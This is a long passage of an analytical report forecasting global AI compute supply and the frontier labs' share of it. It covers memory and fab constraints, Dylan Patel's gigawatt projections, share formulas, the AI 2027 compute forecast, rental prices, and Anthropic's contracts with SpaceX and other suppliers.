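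Expensive memory also reduces how much compute a given capital budget buys. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026. If memory prices doubled and nothing else changed, the same equipment would cost 30% more, and a fixed budget would buy 23% less of it. Dylan Patel expects memory prices to double or triple again. Price-performance could then improve by less than 49% a year, or even less than 30%, and part of the growth in capital spending would pay for higher prices instead of more compute.

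### Power equipment and sites

Dylan Patel considers electricity a smaller obstacle than chips, although he says that both power and data centres have limited growth in recent years. Companies that cannot get a grid connection in time can generate power on site with gas turbines. Turbines are also scarce, and some early buyers have tried to resell theirs at a profit. But many more companies can make power equipment than can make EUV machines, so Patel expects the shortage to ease within a couple of years.

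Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months, and xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years on average. Developers usually build them in stages, so part of a site can start operating before the rest is finished. Late construction can still delay individual projects, and Dylan Patel says it caused several cloud companies to bring less capacity online in early 2026 than they had promised. But if fabs take longer to build than data centres, chip supply will limit how fast the world's total compute can grow.

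### Gigawatts added from 2026 to 2028

In the later interview, Dylan Patel described a path in which the world adds 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. He called 80 gigawatts in 2028 an upper bound. His firm, SemiAnalysis, sells detailed supply-chain data to investors and companies, so his figures draw on far more information than he publishes, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

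The figure for 2026 agrees with the stock model. A gigawatt of GB200 chips provides about 1.2 million H100e, so 30 gigawatts would provide about 36 million, slightly more than the 29 to 33 million in the table. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the new chips do less work per watt and the forecast may include power for cooling.

His path implies slower growth in later years than the table does. Additions in gigawatts rise 1.67-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. If computing power per watt improves by 30% to 49% a year, as computing power per dollar has, new supply grows 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold in 2028. For new supply to grow 2.5-fold again in 2028, computing power per watt would have to rise by almost 80% that year, which a new generation of chips can deliver, but not every year.

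Dwarkesh Patel doubted that supply would stay so limited when AI earned so much. He estimated that about $6 billion spent on a fab, including its machines and clean rooms, creates the capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the chips made in the first year bring in $500 billion over five years, those made in the second year $400 billion, and so on:

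$100 billion × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = $1.5 trillion

Even if half of that went to data centres, power and other costs, a dollar spent on the fab would lead to more than $100 of revenue. He argued that with so much to gain, someone would surely pay to make more mirrors.

His revenue figure looks high. Dylan Patel says the most Anthropic has earned per gigawatt is about $50 billion a year, which is half that figure. Even half would be a very large incentive, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

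Dylan Patel agreed that high profits would eventually increase supply, but said the effect would take years to reach the companies at the far end of the supply chain. Earlier in 2026, Zeiss did not expect to need enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. It now plans to supply that many by the end of the decade, though he thinks demand already justifies more. Suppliers have lost money after several past booms, so they hesitate to build for demand that may not last. The labs could persuade them with a large payment, but every other company whose capacity limits production would need a similar one. He doubts this will happen before 2029, because the labs' revenue is still much smaller than the industry's capital spending.

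Dylan Patel has the better case on timing. Memory prices tripled and manufacturers responded by building fabs, which fits Dwarkesh Patel's argument, but those fabs will supply little before 2028. High profits today can do little to raise output in 2027, though they could raise it substantially by the early 2030s, when a forecast based on ASML's current plans would be too low.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, extends a similar outlook to 2031. It projects that the world's capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, with annual growth falling from around 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. Computing power would grow faster than capacity in gigawatts. The forecast takes its figure of 700 EUV machines from Dylan Patel, so it adds little independent support for his view. It also assumes that AI gets half of all EUV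 capacity, enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts of new chips between 2026 and 2031. A larger share would allow faster growth.

### Why longer lead times could slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the size of AI investments would slow the growth of compute. Since nobody knows how well an investment a thousand times larger would pay, investors prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns after each one. Larger steps require slower kinds of construction, so investors wait longer to judge the results and commit to the next step.

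| What the expansion requires | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

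Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time, though it thought a smaller effect plausible. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed in this way so far. It grew more than 2.2-fold in 2025, and the company expects it to do so again in 2026. Investors have also not waited for results as long as the argument assumes. Google is paying deposits on turbines for 2028 before it knows how its 2026 data centres will perform, and Nvidia has been negotiating three-year contracts with memory makers. When companies start the next expansion before the last one has paid off, a longer lead time delays the first new capacity but does not necessarily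 slow later rounds.

The argument applies better to the companies that supply chips than to those that buy them. Memory makers waited for prices to rise before building new fabs, which then took another two years. Growth could therefore slow first in the supply of memory and wafers, even while labs and hyperscalers were willing to spend more.

### Permits and limits on data centres

Governments can also slow construction. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though not every project needs one. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI expected these reviews to matter less under current politics and noted that companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money to build.

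If a single US state such as Texas pauses approvals, the pause mainly delays growth in world supply. Europe 2031 argues that chip production is already close to its maximum, wherever the chips end up. As long as chips are scarcer than sites, a developer that cannot build in one state can use the same chips in another. It may lose a year or two finding land and power, and some chips may sit unused in the meantime. A pause that covers only new projects would have most of its effect on capacity after about two years, because a very large site takes that long to build.

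Limits across the whole United States would be much harder to avoid. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will hold a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031. It puts announced gigawatt-scale projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil at almost 24 gigawatts, and forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. Together, these would total about 45 gigawatts even if developers completed every project, which is less than Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2027 alone.

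Public opposition could make such limits more likely. Dylan Patel expects the memory shortage to turn more people against AI as phones and computers become more expensive. He estimates that higher memory and storage costs could add about $250 to the price of an iPhone.

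## When the headroom would run out

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share will reach 80% in early 2031. Modest changes in either growth rate can move that date to late 2028 or to 2035. Whatever the date, fourfold growth would have to end while the labs' share was still well below 100%, because by then they would need more new chips each year than the world makes.

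### The share formula

A group of labs that grows faster than the world increases its share by the same proportion every year:

share after t years = starting share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^t

Solving for t gives the time it takes to reach a chosen share:

t = ln(target share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(lab growth ÷ world growth)

In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and expand their own stock fourfold a year, while the world's stock grows threefold. Their share therefore rises by a third each year, reaching 40% after 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33) and 80% after 4.8 years.

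These figures are shares of the stock. The labs' share of new supply is higher, because a group that grows fourfold adds three times its starting compute, while a world that grows threefold adds only twice its own:

share of new supply = share at the start of the year × (lab growth − 1) ÷ (world growth − 1)

Applied to Epoch AI's illustration, the two formulas give these results.

| Year | Share of new supply during the year | Share of stock at the end of the year |
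|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 84% |
| 6 | 126% | 112% |

In year five, the two labs would take almost every AI chip that came into use anywhere, and growing fourfold again in year six would be impossible. At these growth rates, labs that begin a year with more than two-thirds of the stock cannot grow fourfold on new chips alone and would have to take over chips that other companies already use.

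In 2025, the frontier labs also took a larger share of new supply than they held of the total stock. If the working stock tripled to 16 million H100e that year, OpenAI and Anthropic took about 22% of the new supply and ended the year with 18% of the stock. All five frontier labs together took about 44% and ended with about 38%.

### How the date depends on the growth rates

The next table gives the date when the labs' share would reach 80%, counting from December 2025. "Falling to 2.2" means the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, 2.3-fold in 2027 and about 2.2-fold a year after that, as it would if new supply grew 2.2-fold a year. "Slowing to 3" means the labs' compute grows fourfold in 2026, 3.5-fold in 2027 and threefold a year from 2028.

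| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | OpenAI and Anthropic, from 18% | All five labs, from 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling to 2.2 | late 2028 | mid-2027 |
| slowing to 3 | falling to 2.2 | end of 2029 | mid-2027 |
| 4 | 3 | early 2031 | mid-2028 |
| 4 | 3.3 | late 2033 | late 2029 |
| 3.5 | 3 | late 2035 | late 2030 |
| slowing to 3 | 3 | never (share stays at 28%) | never (share stays at 59%) |

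The ratio between the two growth rates matters much more than the starting share. If chips take six months to install instead of three, OpenAI and Anthropic may have started with 24% of the stock. They would then reach 80% only one year sooner, assuming their compute grows 4x a year and the total stock grows 3x. Reducing the labs' growth from 4x to 3.5x a year delays the date by four and a half years.

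The world's growth rate is now better known than the labs'. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that includes the 2023 rush for chips and is probably too high for the coming years. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth at 2.6-fold. At that rate of world growth, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 80% in mid-2029 if they grew fourfold a year, but not until 2036 if they grew threefold, so their own growth rate is the most important unknown.

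Growth in the world's compute could also recover. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), the five largest hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. If spending on chips rose as fast and price-performance improved by 30% to 49%, new supply would grow 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold. The actual increase will likely be smaller, since some of the spending goes to more expensive memory and to sites that will open years from now.

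The labs' plans suggest that their compute will grow somewhat less than fourfold a year after 2026. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI interprets this as perhaps 12 gigawatts, which would mean that OpenAI's power capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025. In 2024 and 2025, the company's compute grew about a third faster than its power capacity. If that continued, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, two labs growing at OpenAI's rate would together reach an 80% share in late 2031.

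Anthropic has signed contracts that could support similar growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once fully delivered. Dylan Patel puts the usual price at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, so this would pay for 7 to 10 gigawatts. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If all of the contracted capacity arrived by the end of 2027, Anthropic's total would grow about 2.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

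The dates for all five labs are probably too early. With growth in the world's compute falling to a factor of 2.2, fourfold growth would have required the five to take 78% of new supply in 2026, up from 44% a year before. SpaceXAI did not keep up that pace, and Google still assigns about half of its machine learning compute to its cloud business. Some of that compute goes to Anthropic, but moving chips between the five labs does not raise their combined share.

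### Dylan Patel's forecast

In August 2026, Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added that year and would take 40% to 50% in 2027. Epoch AI's illustration uses similar shares for its first two years, 30% and 40%. Patel also predicted that the two labs would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

Patel's figures for 2026 are roughly consistent with each other. If the two labs take 30% of the 30 gigawatts added, they gain 9 gigawatts, which would bring them from about 3.3 gigawatts to 12.3, or around 6 each. Patel says that both will end the year above 5. Ending at exactly 5 each would mean taking 22% of the additions. The 2027 figure rests on contracts the labs have already signed, and cloud companies usually find a customer before they build. For 2028 he extends the trend, so less evidence supports that part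 of the forecast.

The claim of a majority can be tested by adding up the yearly figures:

1. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 gigawatts.
2. In 2026 they add 30% of 30 gigawatts, which brings them to about 12.
3. In 2027 they add 40% to 50% of 50 gigawatts, for a total of 32 to 37.
4. In 2028 the world adds 70 gigawatts. If the labs take between 50% and 70% of this, they finish with 67 to 86.

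Patel agreed with his interviewer that the world would have about 200 gigawatts by then. The two labs would therefore have 34% to 43% of the total.

Patel responds that gigawatts understate the labs' position because most of their chips will be new, and that the chips companies are now installing do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. This does help the labs. If each year's chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, the labs would have between 40% and 52% of computing power at the end of 2028.

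However, newer chips alone cannot give the labs a majority of the stock, because other buyers also get new chips each year. If everyone's purchases in a given year are about equally good, the labs' share of the stock is an average of their past shares of new supply, so it cannot exceed the largest of those shares. Labs that take half of the additions in 2028, and less in every earlier year, will own or rent less than half of the stock no matter how quickly chips improve. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need about two-thirds of 2028's additions to reach 50%.

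That is close to a level Dylan Patel doubts they can reach. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that each lab's power might keep tripling, to more than 50 gigawatts each by the end of 2028. Dylan Patel replied that the two labs would have to buy 70% to 80% of that year's additions, which "may be a little difficult". He said they would have to pay far more for compute than they do now, and he wasn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would be willing to sell so much. On his central forecast, the labs would need an even larger share. Starting from about 35 gigawatts, they would need another 65 to reach 100, which is 93% of the 70 gigawatts he expects the world to add. A share of 80% would be enough only if the world added 80 gigawatts, his upper bound.

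A majority in 2028 would be easier to reach if the labs got better chips than other buyers, particularly buyers in China, whose domestic chips do much less work per watt. The choice of measure could also favour the labs. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agentic inference in mid-2026 but only 50% of its 8-bit compute. A lab with many of the newest chips would therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its compute measured in H100e. Even so, a majority in 2029 seems better supported than one in 2028.

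The forecast also depends on the world adding 150 gigawatts in three years. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports a much lower projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects data centres to add 120 gigawatts by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. That would be 90 gigawatts of AI capacity, or a little over 20 a year. If the agency is right, two labs that tripled their power every year would need almost all of it by the end of 2028. But the IEA's figure looks too low, because chip sales already point to additions of nearly 30 gigawatts in 2026, and construction would have to slow down soon to match the projection.

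### The AI 2027 forecast compared with events

An older forecast allows a partial check on this kind of reasoning. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. One of its supplements, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), projected how the world's compute would grow and who would use it. (Europe 2031's later forecast has the same title.)

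Dean expected the world's compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading lab's share of it to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so the leading lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. He used OpenAI as his example of the leader. The table compares his figures for the leader's share with those implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, assuming 16 million H100e were working.

| Lab | Dean, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
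|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| All five | 21% | 38% | 65% |

At a steady rate of increase, the five labs would have gone from 21% to about 31% in the first year. They reached 38%, although part of the difference comes from the starting point, which Epoch AI would put at about 27%. Dean expected the leading lab to have 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about 11%. He forecast a world total of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, slightly below the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold. His forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 is below the 49 to 53 million that recent growth in chip sales implies.

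AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rated compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. It put progress across all its quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario, but Epoch AI's later estimates support its assessment of total compute and the labs' shares.

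Dean was less accurate about which companies would gain. He assumed that xAI would use all the compute it owned and reach 12% of the world's total by the end of 2027. SpaceX has instead rented large amounts to Anthropic and Google. Dean forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic together would have 31% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. Dylan Patel's figures imply a similar share, 29% to 34% of the world's gigawatts, if the world had 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The agreement is encouraging, although Patel was speaking 16 months later and knew much more about the labs' contracts.

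Dean also expected wafer supply to become a constraint after 2027. Growth in chip production would then fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, so new supply would grow only about 1.7-fold a year even with better chips. By his figures, the world would have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 and add about 101 million in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic would start 2028 with 31 million, less than a third of the stock, and would need 93 million of the new H100e to grow fourfold that year. Their fourfold growth could therefore last through 2028 at the very latest.

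### Why the labs would slow before reaching 100%

Some of the world's compute is unavailable to American labs. Dylan Patel expects China to have up to 30 of the world's 200 gigawatts in 2028. He also thinks China could plausibly add 50 of the 90 to 100 gigawatts he expects the world to add in 2029. Because Chinese chips would be less efficient, he equates those 50 gigawatts to about 20 gigawatts of American chips. Even so, around 30% of the computing power added in 2029 would be in China.

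Much of the rest belongs to companies with their own uses for it. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers increased their share of the world's compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. They decide how much of their compute to rent out. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies held about 5% of the working stock, the other three frontier labs used 20%, and Google and Meta used another 9% for purposes other than frontier AI. If all of these users kept their shares, OpenAI and Anthropic could use at most 66%. At growth rates of 4 and 3, they would reach that level in mid-2030, less than a year before they would otherwise reach 80%.

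These shares can change. Meta and SpaceX could rent out more of what they build, or Google could give DeepMind more and its cloud customers less. Existing rental contracts also delay the labs' access to compute, but this effect fades as the stock of chips grows. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips in use today will make up only 16% of it in two years. Contracts for chips that do not yet exist are a more lasting obstacle, because buyers often commit to capacity a year or more before it opens.

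The labs might also slow down while there is still plenty of headroom. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers were planning production around orders from the same few customers. He said there were limits to how fast companies could open new data centres and how much compute buyers would want. Altman has an interest in discouraging chipmakers from counting on OpenAI, which is negotiating prices with them, but he also knows its plans better than any forecaster. If the labs order less than their suppliers expect, the labs' share will level off for reasons unrelated to the world's total supply.

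For any of these reasons, the slowdown would probably take several years. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic can never get more than 60% of new supply, their compute otherwise grows fourfold a year, and new supply grows 2.2-fold a year. Their compute would then grow fourfold in 2026, 3.7-fold in 2027, 2.6-fold in 2028, 2.4-fold in 2029 and 2.3-fold in 2030. If new supply grew 2.5-fold a year instead, their compute would grow fourfold a year through 2027, 3.2-fold in 2028 and 2.7-fold in 2029. Growth falls most in the year or two after the labs reach the limit. After that, their growth approaches that of the world's supply, and their share of the world's stock of compute approaches 60%.

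This limit applies to the labs as a group. One lab can keep growing fourfold for longer if another grows more slowly, as happened when Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceX. This would be much harder by the end of 2028, because OpenAI and Anthropic would each have perhaps 35 to 40 gigawatts, and few other companies would have enough spare compute for either to quadruple again.

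## What it takes to buy compute away from other users

Almost 10 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 were outside the five frontier labs, but other companies already had uses for most of them. A lab that wants this compute has to pay the current user to give it up or wait for a contract to end. Otherwise it has to order new chips ahead of everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably outbid most other users. In 2026, Anthropic paid SpaceX roughly two to three times the usual price for compute it could use almost immediately, but few owners have had compute to offer on such terms.

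### Who holds the headroom

Epoch AI cautions that labs can't simply take over the rest of the cloud market, because much of it is under long contracts. Dylan Patel explains that these contracts usually come before the data centre because a typical cloud company can't pay for a large site itself. It finds a customer first, then borrows against the signed contract to build. By the time the chips are running, they are already committed to that customer for years.

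Other owners of compute need it for their own businesses. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud division. Time spent rose 5% on Facebook and 30% on Instagram videos, and Meta attributes much of this to AI recommendations. Epoch AI thinks that several years of scaling up these systems could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta.

Meta's recommendation systems used about 0.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 850 megawatts if its chips were as efficient as OpenAI's. Even $20 billion a year would come to about $24 million per megawatt, well above the usual rental price. This is an average, so Meta could rent out its least useful chips for less, but a lab would have to offer a high price to get most of the chips these systems use.

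### What a lab can afford to pay

Dylan Patel estimates that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from it. A company that earns $18 million per megawatt can pay the usual price and make a profit, but it would have to drop out if a lab offered $25 million. The most a lab can pay without falling short of its target is:

highest price = revenue per megawatt × (1 − share of revenue needed for other costs and profit)

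| Revenue per megawatt | Highest price if the lab needs 20% for other costs and profit | If it needs 50% | If it needs 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $20 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| $100 million | $80 million | $50 million | $30 million |

Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% or more of the compute added in 2028. He suggests they could eventually earn $100 million per megawatt and pay $50 million, the middle case in the bottom row.

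These are one analyst's estimates, but other figures support his cost estimate. An H100 rented at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year and draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a megawatt of H100s costs about $12 million a year. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If it averaged 1.25 gigawatts over the year, it paid about $13 million per megawatt.

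His revenue figure looks too high for a lab's whole fleet. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it shows that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, up from $0.40 in early 2025. If compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that is $21 million to $31 million of revenue per megawatt.

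The $50 million may instead refer only to compute that serves customers. Patel gives the example of a lab that spends $10 on inference capacity, earns $50 and puts the profit into training. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. That implies $68 million to $103 million per megawatt of serving capacity, so Patel's figure is, if anything, low.

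The two measures apply to different purchases. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. If an extra megawatt goes entirely to those customers, it could bring in close to $68 million. Partner fees and marketing take about 19% of revenue, which would leave $55 million, so the megawatt could be worth buying even at $40 million. But the next customers may be less profitable than the existing ones.

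A lab that wants a much larger share of the world's compute will use most of it for research, which brings in no revenue at first, so its average revenue across the whole fleet matters more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs other than compute took about 44% of its revenue, leaving at most 56% for compute if it was to avoid an operating loss. Its revenue was $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, so its break-even price for compute was only $12 million to $17 million per megawatt, close to the usual price.

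To break even while paying $25 million per megawatt for all its compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $45 million per megawatt. At a price of $50 million, it would need about $89 million. Patel thinks the leading labs could reach $70 million to $80 million by the end of 2027, but he considers this uncertain. The required revenue would be lower if other costs grew more slowly than revenue, or if much of Anthropic's compute remained on older, cheaper contracts.

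### Rental prices in 2026

The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 would increase the cost of the H100s discussed above from $12 million to almost $16 million per megawatt. Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Rates were still rising in October, according to *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* by the broker Hargreaves Lansdown.

Individual contracts suggest two price levels. Prices for capacity not yet built are fairly close to Patel's range. Anthropic agreed to pay the cloud company Nscale up to $44.6 billion into 2033. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that this covers about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, which should start operating by late 2027. If Anthropic pays the full amount over five to six years, the price is $16 million to $19 million per megawatt a year. It would be higher if the 460 megawatts include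 cooling.

Compute available now or within months costs much more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal*. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour. If the chips draw as much power as GB200s, Google is paying around $48 million per megawatt per year. Patel puts the price at $40 million, which would be consistent with chips that draw somewhat more power.

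At $40 million per megawatt, SpaceX would recover the cost of the data centre in about a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that building one costs $38 million per megawatt. But Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Most suppliers need a signed customer before they can borrow, so they can't hold back finished capacity for a desperate buyer. SpaceX and Meta have enough money of their own to build first and choose a customer later.

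Long contracts keep the average price of compute from rising as quickly as the price of extra capacity. Anthropic bought compute both ways in the third quarter, when short-term capacity cost it $5 billion, half of its compute bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70.

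### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is the clearest case of one frontier lab taking over compute from another. In early May 2026 Anthropic was so short of capacity that it limited how much its paying customers could use. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and lifted some of the limits.

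SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The fee was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreements also covered some capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next Grok model. The fee would pay for 375 to 600 megawatts at the $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year that Patel gives for SpaceX's leases.

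The two companies enlarged the deal several times between May and October.

| Date of the account | Maximum Anthropic could pay | Monthly fee at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | nearly $45 billion | $1.25 billion |
| September 2026 | $84.5 billion | not reported |
| October and November 2026 | $120.5 billion | about $3.1 billion |

Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the full capacity in December 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The fee would then be about $37 billion a year, enough to rent 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts at Patel's prices. SpaceX expects to have around 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so Anthropic could be renting about a third to half of SpaceX's capacity.

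SpaceX's accounts show that the payments had already grown by the summer. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, contributed 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month. It matches Anthropic's spending on short-term compute in the same quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied most of that capacity.

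Only a small part of the $120.5 billion is certain. The agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can end them with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) gives the earliest end dates as late April and late June. From December through June, Anthropic would pay at most seven months of fees, or about $22 billion.

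SpaceX wanted this flexibility. Elon Musk said the lease was short because "we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. On 11 November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated online, according to which the contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. As of Infobae's report on 17 November, neither company had announced a cancellation.

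Earlier in the year, PitchBook (2026) estimated that a sudden end to the lease would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion to move the work elsewhere, and the lease has since more than doubled. If Anthropic has a little over 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, as Patel expects, SpaceX will provide roughly 20% to 30% of it.

The lease supports Patel's account of how compute moves to the highest bidder. SpaceX now earns its AI revenue mainly by renting out data centres, not from its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). But SpaceX was an unusually willing seller, because it had built a great deal of compute without finding a customer first and its models earned much less than Anthropic's. Google and Amazon, by contrast, have large cloud businesses whose customers already pay for the compute.

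### What Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered

Most of the labs' future growth depends on contracts for new capacity. Tom's Hardware compiled these terms from Anthropic's October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? | When the capacity is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about $161.2 billion | No, except after a default | some in 2026, more from 2027 |
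| Google | at least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Not stated | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 | in full by December 2026, into 2029 |
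| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery | late 2027, into 2033 |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | In part, if Lambda can't lease the building in time | into 2034 |
| AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | Only if AMD breaks the contract | first chips in 2027 |

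Anthropic can't easily avoid paying about $431 billion under its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, excluding the separate estimate for 2028 to 2031. If it uses less than the minimum agreed with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Nscale charges only for capacity it has delivered.

Press reports give different totals because they count different things and Anthropic kept signing new deals. The $518 billion in CNA's title comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, and about 80% of it could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use. Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* repeats, adds the cost of the TPU capacity expected from 2028 to 2031 to $417 billion of agreements. Tom's Hardware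 got $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal in the table, counting the SpaceX deal at its maximum value.

Anthropic's own total is higher than any of these. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, its amended prospectus of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of obligations and a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments without fixed commitments. The amendment of 10 November raised the obligations to $900.9 billion. Nearly all of that is for compute and infrastructure, and the payments continue until 2045.

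Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that would pay for 4.7 to 7.1 gigawatts for a year, which is consistent with Patel's estimate of more than 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The true capacity is probably near the lower end of that range, or below it, if the SpaceX fees are a large part of the $70.7 billion.

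These contracts help Anthropic compete for compute in 2027 and 2028. A rival can't take the capacity by offering more later, and Anthropic is less exposed to further price rises. But Anthropic must keep paying even if demand for Claude is lower than expected. Suppliers can also deliver late, so a signed contract for 2027 is weaker evidence that Anthropic will have compute that year than a finished data center is.

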